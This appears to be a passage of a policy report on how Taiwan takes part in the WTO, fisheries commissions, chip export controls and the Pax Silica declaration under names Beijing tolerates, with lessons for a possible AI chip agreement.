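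## Membership under another name in the WTO and fisheries bodies

A few international bodies admit Taiwan as something other than a state and let it vote on the rules it has to follow. It is a customs territory in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a "fishing entity" in several commissions that manage tuna and other ocean fish.

### A customs territory in the WTO

Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement opens membership to any state "or separate customs territory" that has "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs and trade rules. Taiwan sets its own, so it qualifies whether or not it is a state. A note at the end of the agreement defines "country" to include any member customs territory, so the rest of the text needs no special clauses for Taiwan.

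The WTO took this rule from its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The ROC was one of the GATT's 23 original parties in 1947 but withdrew in 1950. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO* (Liu 2009) attributes the withdrawal mainly to the ROC's loss of control over the mainland, which left it unable to keep promises it had made on the mainland's behalf. The ROC returned as an observer in 1965 and lost that status after Resolution 2758.

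On 1 January 1990 Taiwan applied to join the GATT again, as the "Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a name that lists the main islands it governs. It applied under Article XXXIII, which let a government apply on behalf of a customs territory without a sponsor.

Hong Kong had joined under a different rule, Article XXVI, which let a member that handled a territory's foreign affairs bring it in by declaring that the territory ran its own trade. Britain made this declaration for Hong Kong on 23 April 1986. If Taiwan had used the same rule, Beijing would have had to sponsor it, and Taiwan would have accepted that Beijing was responsible for its foreign affairs. Liu, relying on the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz, writes that Taiwan is apparently the only customs territory to have joined the trading system since 1947 without a sponsor.

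Beijing objected that Taiwan had no right to apply on its own. It wanted the GATT to consider Taiwan only after China had resumed its own membership, and only with Beijing's approval, according to *GATT Membership for Taiwan* (Qin 1992). China had asked in 1986 to resume its membership, but the talks stalled after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

Other members had commercial reasons to want Taiwan to join. Taiwan's foreign trade in 1990 was $121.9 billion, more than the mainland's $115.4 billion, and membership would require it to lower tariffs and open its financial markets. In a July 1991 letter to Senator Max Baucus, President George H. W. Bush promised to work for Taiwan's accession. According to press reports that Qin cites, the promise helped Bush win senators' support for keeping China's normal trade terms.

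In 1992, GATT members reached a compromise, setting up a working party on "Chinese Taipei" and making Taiwan an observer again. The chairman of the GATT Council declared that all parties agreed there was only one China, and members accepted his proposal that Taiwan should not enter before China did. China's talks were slow, partly because members demanded that it accept special rules, so Taiwan had to wait. When the WTO began in 1995, Taiwan moved its application to Article XII of the WTO Agreement. WTO ministers approved Taiwan's entry on 11 November 2001. China became a member on 11 December, and Taiwan followed on 1 January 2002.

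China joined the WTO before Taiwan but never had a vote on Taiwan's application, because ministers approved it a month before China's membership began. Beijing had influence because other governments wanted China in the organisation. If China had already been a member in 1990, it could have obstructed Taiwan from inside, as it has in other bodies.

Taiwan has one vote, like every other member, though the WTO normally decides by consensus. It has brought seven cases against other members, mostly about anti-dumping duties and similar barriers, and has taken part in 134 others as a third party, according to *National Implementation of International Economic Law*. Other members can also bring cases against Taiwan, but none has.

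Liu notes that Taiwan maintained numerous barriers to imports from the mainland, some of them open to challenge at the WTO. Beijing may have held back from suing because a lawsuit would have treated Taiwan as a separate member with its own obligations. The WTO's ability to enforce a ruling against Taiwan is untested.

### The fishing entity

Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets, so catch limits would be of little use if it could ignore them. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers fish that migrate long distances or move between national waters and the high seas. Under Article 1(3), the agreement "applies mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes) to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas", according to the text on the legal database vLex. Governments generally understand "fishing entities" to mean Taiwan alone.

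The clause could not bind Taiwan without its consent. The *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, which covers tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific, gave Taiwan a way to consent. A conference in Honolulu adopted it in September 2000 by 19 votes to 2, with China among the three that abstained. The convention created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), and its Annex I deals with fishing entities.

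Under the annex, a fishing entity gives the depositary, New Zealand, a "written instrument" agreeing to be bound "by the regime established by this Convention". This agreement takes effect thirty days later, and the entity can withdraw on a year's notice, as a state can. Taiwan usually fails at the deposit step, but here the negotiators had told the depositary in advance to accept its document. Negotiators of an AI agreement could do the same for a "chip-producing entity".

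Taiwan did not sign the convention. On 5 September 2000 it instead signed a one-page paper, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), which invited "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part. In it, Taiwan declared that it intended to be bound once it had met its domestic legal requirements.

Taipei notified New Zealand on 2 November 2004. The depositary's list, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, gives 2 December as the date of China's accession. China's membership probably took effect that day, since accessions also took thirty days to take effect and the WCPFC's *Convention and Map* lists China among the parties as of November. If so, Beijing filed its accession on 2 November, the same day Taipei filed its notification.

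Taiwan counts as a member wherever the convention refers to members. The commission must allocate catches by consensus, so a formal objection from Taiwan can block an allocation. Most other substantive decisions can go to a vote if consensus fails. A member that loses the vote has 30 days to request a review panel on the ground that the decision "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact" against it. No member has to carry out the decision in the meantime. Taiwan had no such remedy when Clinton banned its wildlife exports in 1994.

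Only the convention's Contracting Parties, the states and similar bodies that formally joined it, can supply the chairman and vice-chairman, choose the headquarters and the executive director, and invite new states to join. At the commission's first session, in December 2004, a Chinese official became vice-chairman. Taiwan had to pay $161,678 towards the 2005 budget, according to WCPFC's *First Session of the Commission Summary Record* (2004). Contributions depended mostly on catches, so Taiwan's share was almost 17 percent of the total, second only to Japan's and about eight times China's.

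Disputes between states go through the procedures of the Fish Stocks Agreement, which can lead to an international court. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute involving a fishing entity, either can demand final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Taiwan and a state could therefore bring claims against each other without asking a court to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

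Other fisheries bodies have copied this arrangement. The convention for tuna in the eastern Pacific includes a fishing entity among the "Members of the Commission" if it has formally committed itself to the rules, according to a text hosted by the University of Oregon. Taiwan joined China, Russia and others in negotiating a newer North Pacific convention, concluded in 2011. Taiwan can vote under that convention but cannot hold the chair or vice-chair, the Taipei Times reported in 2013.

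### The Atlantic tuna sanctions of 2005

Taiwan had a weaker position in the Atlantic. The convention of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is open only to governments that belong to the UN or one of its specialised agencies. Taiwan took part as a cooperating non-party, without a vote.

Taiwan had also been catching too much bigeye tuna, a valuable species eaten as sashimi in Japan. ICCAT (2004) gave Taiwan a limit of 16,500 tonnes a year but cut this to 14,900 tonnes from 2005 to 2009, deducting 1,600 tonnes a year because Taiwan had exceeded its 2003 limit by 8,000 tonnes. China had overfished too, and lost 500 tonnes a year over the same period.

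The commission also formally identified Taiwan under its rules on trade measures, for excessive catches and "laundering", in which vessels misreport where or by whom fish were caught. A year later it decided that Taiwan had done too little. At a meeting in Seville in November 2005, ICCAT (2005) cut the limit for 2006 to 4,600 tonnes and set strict conditions:

- Sixty vessels fishing for albacore, another tuna, could keep up to 1,300 tonnes of bigeye that they caught by accident.
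- Only 15 vessels could fish for bigeye deliberately, with 220 tonnes each. They had to carry observers, report their catch daily and submit to inspection in Cape Town or Las Palmas every three months.
- Taiwan had to scrap 160 large vessels by the end of 2006, 40 more than it had already promised.
- If Taiwan did not comply, the commission would decide on trade restrictions at its next annual meeting.

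The Canadian government valued the cut at about $100 million, according to World Fishing. But the government measured the cut from 16,500 tonnes, leaving out a deduction that Taiwan already owed. After that deduction, the starting point was 14,900 tonnes and the cut was 10,300 tonnes, or 69 percent, worth about $87 million at the same price.

Taiwan objected to the decision but complied with it. Within days, Premier Frank Hsieh said that Taiwan was willing to follow international fishing rules. On 1 December, the head of its deep-sea fisheries division, Tsay Tzu-yaw, still called the decision harsh and said that Taiwan had not settled its response. AIT officials told Tsay that the United States considered the decision fair and wanted Taiwan to stay in the commission. The New Zealand news site Scoop republished the leaked AIT cable that describes the conversation (*Cablegate*, 2005).

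Another cable on Scoop reports the fishing industry's more bitter view that Japan had picked on Taiwan because, without a vote, it was "basically defenseless". Some South Korean and EU companies also sailed boats under other countries' flags, but their governments could protect them.

Some evidence supports this complaint. According to a third cable, in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Japan proposed similar sanctions in the Pacific commission in December 2005, but Taiwan, which had a vote there, averted them. Taiwan also had a month's warning by then, so its vote may not have been the reason it succeeded. The complaint also does not address the findings against Taiwan's fleet, which had overfished by 8,000 tonnes in a single year.

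Taiwan scrapped the 160 vessels and recalled 34 others from the Atlantic. In September 2006 ICCAT's chair, the American fisheries official William Hogarth, visited Taiwan to discuss its progress and urged tighter control of the fleet, according to Scoop's *Cablegate*. Two months later the commission restored the limit to 14,900 tonnes. Fisheries officials told the Taipei Times that members were satisfied with Taiwan's efforts. According to an AIT cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2006), the decision was unanimous and Taiwan acknowledged American help in arranging it. The commission now required observers on only 10 percent of vessels. Taiwan could send 64 vessels to the Atlantic but planned to send 49.

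The sanctions changed Taiwan's behaviour in a year, much faster than American pressure had ended its nuclear weapons programme. ICCAT controlled legal access to the fish, and its members could also close their markets, including Japan's, where Taiwan's freezer vessels sold much of their best tuna. Compliance was also easy to check, because scrapped boats can be counted.

Illegal fishing was harder to stop. Tsay had avoided AIT's questions about Taiwanese-owned vessels registered in other countries, and law-abiding crews complained that they were suffering for those vessels' offences. ICCAT (2006) required Taiwan to keep investigating illegal fishing by its residents and to report again in 2007.

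### The names Beijing accepted

Each of these arrangements also needed a name for Taiwan that Beijing could tolerate. After 1971 Beijing's policy, as Qin describes it, was that Taiwan should appear abroad only as "Taiwan, China" or "Taipei, China". "Chinese Taipei" came from the Olympics. The International Olympic Committee had stopped Taiwan from competing as the Republic of China, and after a lawsuit in Lausanne the two sides agreed on the new name in March 1981. (Qin gives the Olympic name as "Taipei, China", but that is the one the Asian Development Bank uses.)

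"Taipei, China" reads like the name of a city in China. The adjective in "Chinese Taipei" can refer to culture as well as to a state, so the governments in Beijing and Taipei can each interpret that name in their own way.

| Body | Name for Taiwan | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|
| Interpol, from 1984 | Taiwan, China | Could take part only within China's delegation, without a vote |
| Asian Development Bank, from 1986 | Taipei, China | Member |
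| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), from 1991 | Chinese Taipei | Member |
| WTO, from 2002 | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu (Chinese Taipei) | Member with a vote |
| Pacific tuna commission, from 2004 | Chinese Taipei | Fishing entity with a vote, but cannot chair |
| Atlantic tuna commission, in 2005 | Chinese Taipei | Cooperating non-party without a vote |
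| Indian Ocean tuna commission, in 2005 | Taiwan Province of China | Not a member |

Taiwan helped found the Asian Development Bank and protested when the bank changed Taiwan's membership name to admit China. It boycotted the annual meetings of 1986 and 1987 and returned in 1988, but never officially accepted the name. In 1989 its officials attended the bank's meeting in Beijing, their first visit to the mainland in forty years.

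Taiwan's name in the WTO, the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, lists the islands whose trade Taipei administers and does not call them a country. Hong Kong was already a member as a customs territory, so Beijing could describe Taiwan as another customs territory belonging to China. Beijing could also cite the 1992 statement that there was only one China, and it joined the WTO before Taiwan did.

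The Pacific convention has a more explicit safeguard in Annex I, which ends by stating that its provisions on participation are "solely for the purposes of this Convention". Taiwan therefore cannot cite its seat there as proof of statehood elsewhere. In 1991, Beijing's delegation similarly told reporters that the APEC arrangement would not apply to other international bodies.

Agreeing on a name has not prevented arguments about what Taiwan may do under it. At an ICCAT meeting in Morocco in 2000, Taiwan tried to submit a proposal, and China objected that only members could do so, although the rules of procedure did not say this. At later meetings, the secretariat labelled Taiwan's proposals "information papers".

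The Indian Ocean commission belongs to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so Taiwan could not join it even as a fishing entity. In 2005 the commission also wanted to limit Taiwan's bigeye catch to 35,000 tonnes a year. Its resolution used Beijing's preferred name, "Taiwan Province of China", but the commission could only "request" that Taiwan comply.

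## Chip export controls and the Pax Silica declaration

Taiwan has a seat on several of the commissions that limit its fishing fleet, but not in any of the four groups of governments that agree on which weapons-related goods need an export licence. It still applies those groups' lists to its own exporters. Its chipmakers also obey American limits on sales to China, and did so for years before Taiwan's government made Washington any promise about such limits.

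### Copying the lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the group that matters most for chips. Its members list conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list includes some kinds of chips and many chipmaking machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same for nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles and drones, and the Australia Group for goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons. None of the four groups is based on a treaty. The members agree on a list, then each government writes it into its own law and decides for itself which sales to license.

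The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement admit new members only if all existing members consent. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Russia to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Taiwan has little hope of joining either. But both groups publish their control lists, and non-members can copy them without permission.

Taiwan does this for all four groups, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a page from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2009, Taiwan adopted the European Union's lists of dual-use goods and military equipment. The EU's dual-use list already combines the four groups' lists, so Taiwan doesn't have to combine them itself.

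Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs reviews the lists every year. In November 2025 it proposed adding 18 items, including quantum computers, advanced 3D printers and equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures, and gave companies 60 days to comment. A ministry official told the Taipei Times that the revision drew on the four groups' rules and on the Chemical Weapons Convention, another treaty that Taiwan is not a party to.

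Taiwan loses less by copying the export control groups' rules than it does by copying most treaties, because the groups have no inspectors or courts and even a full member answers mainly to its own law. But Taiwan misses the meetings where members decide what to control, a drawback for a place that makes so many of the chips. It also misses the notices members send each other about sales they have refused. If Japan turned down a suspicious buyer, the buyer could try a Taiwanese supplier, and officials in Taipei might not hear about the refusal unless Japan told them.

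### Permits and penalties

The lists have legal force in Taiwan through Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) is the English text as last amended. The Act calls the listed items "strategic high-tech goods" and forbids anyone to export them without permission. The licensing procedure is in Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023). A Taiwanese company that wanted to sell a listed etching machine to a factory in Malaysia would go through these steps:

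1. The company checks the machine against the ministry's list of goods and the buyer against its list of restricted buyers, known as the entity list. Since 2004 Taiwan has also had a "catch-all" rule, under which an unlisted item can need a permit if its intended use or user is a concern.
2. The company applies to the ministry's International Trade Administration. It submits the sales documents and a written assurance, from the buyer or the buyer's government, of who will use the machine and for what.
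3. If the machine originally came from a country that controls re-exports, the company must also submit that country's written approval.
4. The permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can last two years if the destination belongs to all four groups, and three years if the exporter has an approved internal compliance programme.
5. The company keeps its records for five years. Officials can demand to see them and ask where the machine ended up.

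The third step already gives foreign governments a veto within Taiwan's procedure. If US law requires American consent to resell a listed American machine abroad, a dealer in Taipei cannot get a Taiwanese permit without that consent. Taiwan wrote this into its regulations without needing a treaty.

Penalties depend on the destination. Anyone who sends listed goods to a "restricted region" without permission faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500), or both. The trade authority must also suspend the offender from trading for between a month and a year, or cancel its registration as an exporter. Sending the goods elsewhere without permission normally carries no prison sentence, only an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a suspension, or the loss of registration. TSMC could easily afford the fine but could hardly do business without its registration.

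Under this scheme, Taiwan used to class China as a restricted area along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012). That year the ministry proposed treating China as an ordinary destination except for twelve kinds of chipmaking machinery, such as lithography machines, etchers and ion implanters. The International Energy Agency's policy database lists the same twelve categories in its entry *Strategic High-tech Commodities*.

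As late as June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026). A trader could go to prison for sending China a lithography machine without a permit, but apparently not for sending it finished AI chips. In 2012 the concern was that China would learn to make advanced chips, and the possibility that it would buy them in bulk to train AI models was not yet a reason for controls.

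### Who can change the lists

The Ministry of Economic Affairs can close this gap by itself, without a vote in the Legislative Yuan. Article 13 lets it decide which goods need permits and which areas are restricted, and it only has to publish its decision in the government gazette and on its website. Under the ministry's enforcement rules, the notice takes effect on the day of publication or on another date the ministry chooses.

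Legislators do vote on broader measures. A ban or control on trade with a particular country under Article 5 needs the Executive Yuan's approval and must go to the Legislative Yuan for ratification within a month of its publication. The same applies under Article 6 if the ministry suspends exports of some goods to a country, even where an international agreement requires the suspension.

The line between these powers is unclear. If the ministry required a permit for every advanced AI chip and then refused every application from a Chinese buyer, it would stop those exports to China without asking the legislature. If its notice named China as a restricted area for AI chips, it would also make unlicensed sales punishable by five years in prison. Legislators who disliked the policy could fairly complain that officials had widened a criminal offence without a vote, although the legislature gave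 them that power.

Under an AI agreement, this power would let the ministry adopt each new definition of an AI chip by notice, without another vote in the Legislative Yuan. But the ministry would need to change how it judges permit applications. The official who spoke to the Taipei Times in 2025 said the ministry issues permits after confirming that the goods will not help spread weapons of mass destruction. Chips for a data centre that trains commercial AI models would easily pass that test. Article 13 is broad enough to allow a different test, since its stated purposes include national security and carrying out international agreements.

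The greater limitation is that Article 13 covers only trade, so it could not cap how many chips TSMC makes or restrict sales to a data centre in Taiwan. Article 24 lets trade officials demand and inspect an exporter's business records. Companies that refuse face a fine or a suspension from trading. But these officials are Taiwanese, and Article 25 requires them to keep commercially sensitive information confidential except for official use.

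### How American rules reach Taiwanese factories

The United States applies its own export controls to TSMC without waiting for Taiwan to act. Its foreign direct product rule extends these controls to some goods made entirely abroad. The rule has several versions, each of which combines a test of how a product was made with a test of where it is going.

A chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC's advanced chips meet this test almost automatically because its factories depend on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most of its customers design their chips with American software. The destination test covers sales that involve certain blacklisted companies, such as Huawei, and sales of powerful AI chips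 to China and some other countries.

A chip that meets both tests needs an American licence. If a company in Shenzhen designed an AI processor and ordered it from TSMC's factory in Tainan, TSMC would need that licence before shipping the chip, even if it travelled only from Taiwan to China and no American bought or sold it.

The US government developed the rule in this form to deal with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. It put Huawei on its own entity list in 2019, but TSMC could still make many of Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In 2020 Washington ended this by blocking Huawei from getting chips made with American technology or software, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, as Fortune (2024) recounts. In October 2022 the United States added much wider controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.

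TSMC obeys American export controls because the United States can punish it directly. American law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Washington could also forbid American companies to supply TSMC or service its machines, which would be far worse than a fine. Most of TSMC's largest customers are also American.

The rule treats a Taiwanese chip as though it were American, much as the nuclear arrangement treats a German pump. But Taiwan agreed to the nuclear arrangement and received fuel in return, whereas Washington imposed the chip rule on its own.

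That lets the United States use the rule quickly, but it makes the rule hard for others to rely on. The United States can issue a licence for a sale that the rule would otherwise block, and it can tighten or loosen the whole rule without consulting Taipei. It would be strange for China to join an AI agreement that depended on the rule, because China is its main target. Under such an agreement, American officials would also decide whether American companies' orders at TSMC complied.

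### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

The rule also failed badly at least once. In the autumn of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found silicon made by TSMC inside. The rule was supposed to have kept Huawei from buying such parts for the previous four years.

The part matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China advanced chips, at seven nanometres or below, that customers could use for AI. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports these events. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei, to its blacklist, Verdict reported.

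Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. The Japan Times (2025) published this figure and reported, citing two unnamed sources, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. If the maximum penalty is twice the value of the sales, a fine of that size would imply chips worth at least $500 million. In 2023, the United States fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei. No settlement with TSMC appears to have become public since the Japan Times report.

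Heim's figure is an outside estimate. TSMC can count the chips it made for Sophgo, but only Huawei and its suppliers know how many of them went into processors. Even half that number would be a large diversion.

The case also exposes a weakness in using factory records to monitor AI chips. TSMC knew what it had made and who had ordered it, but not who would eventually use the chips. Even if a factory counts every chip correctly, a customer can evade monitoring by lying about the final user. A commercial laboratory, rather than TSMC, Taiwan's government or American officials, made the discovery by buying the finished product and opening it. An inspectorate would want to open processors it found in data centres and compare them with TSMC's records.

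American officials responded by relying less on what customers say. The November 2024 order stopped a whole class of shipments to China, whoever the customer was. Two years later, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News, BIS published a draft rule that would require a licence for advanced computing chips designed by companies in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A factory can check where a design company is more easily than where the chips will end up, although a buyer could set up a design company in another country.

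### Taiwan's own controls since 2025

Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its own entity list on 10 June 2025, according to Nusca's (2025) Fortune newsletter. They were among 601 additions, which brought the list to 10,844 companies, organisations and people. Exporters needed a permit to sell strategic goods to anyone on the list. The trade administration said it had drawn mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

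Taiwan was again copying Washington, which had listed Huawei six years earlier. TSMC had long since stopped taking Huawei's orders, so the listing probably mattered more to Taiwan's many smaller suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment. It gave Taiwan's authorities a basis in their own law for acting against sales to Huawei. Previously, they would have had to leave such action largely to the Americans.

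The trade administration added another 265 names and removed 13 on 9 June 2026, bringing the total to more than 11,480. Its announcement, *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*, published on 中央社訊息平台, cites Article 13 as the legal authority and describes a review by several ministries, but does not mention a vote by legislators.

By then a smuggling case had drawn attention to the gap in the law on AI chips. On 20 May 2026 coast guard investigators in Keelung, a port near Taipei, uncovered a suspected scheme to smuggle AI servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer, to China. The Taiwan edition of The Epoch Times reported in July that the Legislative Yuan's legal bureau had since recommended that controls on such goods begin at an earlier stage.

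The ministry moved more slowly than the legislators who wanted action:

- **June.** The ministry confirmed that it was discussing controls on high-end chips with Washington, according to Newtalk新聞's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026). A week later legislators called for tighter controls, and the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told them that work on changing the law had begun. He added that other agencies, including those for national security and finance, had to agree first, as TechNews 科技新報's *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026) reported.
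- **October.** Kung said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison under the existing Foreign Trade Act. He gave no starting date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026).
- **November.** The ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the foreign direct product rule, as Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported.
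- **December.** On the 7th, according to Yam News, the ministry was still drafting the new controls.

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* quotes Kung as saying that the controls would match American ones because "we have made quite some commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade", the trade deal of February 2026. The smuggling case and the trade deal both added pressure for the controls, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Talks with Washington on chip controls were already under way in June.

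Taiwan has reasons to hesitate. Chips and parts for computers and telecoms equipment make up more than 80 percent of its exports to China. Beijing can also retaliate. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. In April 2026 China introduced rules to counter foreign sanctions, and these rules apply outside its borders. Yam News reported that Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could be prosecuted or barred from leaving China if the two sides' rules conflicted.

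Companies are having to adjust before Taiwan's government finishes its rules. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte has held back some server orders for Southeast Asia while it waits for export licences. The region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which build servers for much of the world, are working out how the American draft would affect their deliveries.

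The US foreign direct product rule works well on a company as dependent on the United States as TSMC, but it is much weaker against a small Taiwanese trading firm that has no American business to lose. If Taiwan's own controls take effect, its prosecutors will be able to act against local smugglers of this kind.

### Pax Silica and the guest contributor

Export controls limit where companies may sell. In December 2025 the United States started a broader initiative, Pax Silica, to coordinate friendly governments on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, is a political statement that is not legally binding. Its signatories say they will reduce excessive dependence on other countries, including China, and build links with suppliers they trust.

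The first summit took place in Washington on 12 December. The State Department's list of participants included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan. A separate fact sheet credited Taiwan, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD, with "guest contributions". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He said Taiwan had accepted an invitation and joined the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025).

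Helberg said this was because Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei, the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue. When a Taiwanese reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, Helberg asked for "a little bit of room" for sensitive conversations between Washington and Taipei. Later that month he said Taiwan might sign if the two sides could agree on the text.

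The first of these reasons is weak, because the United States also has economic talks with Japan and South Korea, and both signed. Helberg's reference to sensitive conversations is more revealing, though he did not say what was sensitive. Washington may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, or some of the other governments may have been reluctant to sign alongside Taiwan. Taipei may also have objected to the text. US officials have not publicly given any of these as the reason.

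Taiwan instead has a separate joint statement with the United States, which AIT and TECRO signed on 27 January 2026 at the sixth round of the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue in Virginia. In it, the two sides "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and promise to deepen their cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". They also began setting up working groups (Lin, 2026, *Lai: Taiwan-U.S. joint statement a boost to economic security*). President Lai Ching-te later told visiting American chip executives that the statement gave cooperation "a more institutionalized and strategic foundation" (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2026, *President Lai meets Semiconductor Industry Association delegation*).

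Taiwan's status had changed little by the second summit, in Washington in June. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) calls Taiwan a "non-signatory participant". Isabel Hou, a deputy minister of digital affairs, represented Taiwan. The declaration had 24 signatories by then, including Kazakhstan, Panama and El Salvador, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. Taiwan's position had apparently not changed further by early December.

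European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission signed on behalf of the European Union, one of the new signatories. A signatory therefore does not have to be a state. The declaration also has no formal ratification procedure, so there is no depositary that could reject Taiwan's documents. Taiwan remains outside the declaration even though the usual legal obstacles to its participation are absent. The EU is not a perfect comparison, since no government disputes its right to sign international texts, but the case suggests that careful drafting alone would not get Taiwan into an AI agreement. The Pacific tuna convention worked because its negotiators created a place for Taiwan and were willing to let it participate.

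Taiwan has lost little so far by staying outside the declaration, which gives signatories few rights that Taiwan lacks. That could change as the initiative starts practical projects. At the June summit Helberg announced PaxPass, a system to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs, with $50 million of American funding. The State Department also plans to test a platform in Panama that would record the origin of chips and other AI supplies. If the test succeeds, the department intends to extend the platform to other Pax Silica "countries and economies", which could include Taiwan. Records of where each shipment of chips came from would help anyone monitoring an AI agreement, but they would have large gaps without Taiwan's exports.

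The purpose of Pax Silica is otherwise quite different from limiting AI. At the same summit, nearly three dozen economies signed a statement supporting "pro-growth" AI regulation. China has not signed Pax Silica, and one of the declaration's aims is to reduce dependence on China. A statement in the same form could still be useful if the United States and China ever agreed on limits for AI. AIT and TECRO could sign one endorsing those limits within weeks, and Beijing could ignore it more easily than Taiwan's signature next to its own.

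Such a statement could also avoid review by the Legislative Yuan. Lin's report does not mention any such review of the January text, and the Conclusion of Treaties Act would probably not have required one. The Act covers binding agreements, and endorsing a set of principles creates no obligation that another government could enforce. A statement that committed Taiwan to open TSMC's factories to inspectors would be harder to handle without the legislature, because the government would need legal power over the company to carry it out.

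## The Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement and the Sunflower Movement

The Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement (CSSTA) contained binding obligations, unlike the joint statement of January 2026. Negotiators for Taiwan and mainland China signed it in June 2013, but Taiwan's political parties disagreed about how much say the legislature had. When the governing KMT tried to cut short the legislature's review in March 2014, students occupied its chamber for more than three weeks. Taiwan has never approved the agreement.

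### What each side opened

The CSSTA grew out of the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement (ECFA) of 2010, in which the two sides cut tariffs on some goods and agreed to keep negotiating on services, investment and the rest of their trade. Lin Join-sane of Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and Chen Deming of its mainland counterpart, the Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits, signed the new agreement in Shanghai on 21 June 2013. The two semi-official bodies had also signed the Singapore agreements twenty years earlier.

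According to Chiang's *The Controversial Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement* (2014), China promised to open 80 service sectors to Taiwanese companies, and Taiwan promised to open 64 to Chinese ones. Sectors that a side did not list stayed as they were. Taiwan's list included banks, hospitals and freight companies, as well as hairdressers, laundries and funeral parlours.

Taiwan had allowed investment from the mainland since 2009, and according to Chiang, 51 percent of its service sectors were open before the agreement. By 2013, Chinese companies had invested only $547 million in these sectors, mostly in shops, wholesalers, harbours and banks.

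The two lists had different conditions. Jang Show-ling, an economist at National Taiwan University, compared them in *兩岸服貿協議對我國的衝擊分析* (2013), a critique published within a month of the signing. A Chinese retailer could operate in Taiwan through sole ownership, a partnership, a joint venture or a branch. A Taiwanese retailer with more than 30 shops in China could own at most 65 percent of the business if it sold several brands of goods such as grain, sugar or fertiliser. Taiwanese telecoms companies could enter China only through joint ventures in which they held no more than half the shares. Several other Chinese concessions applied only in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan.

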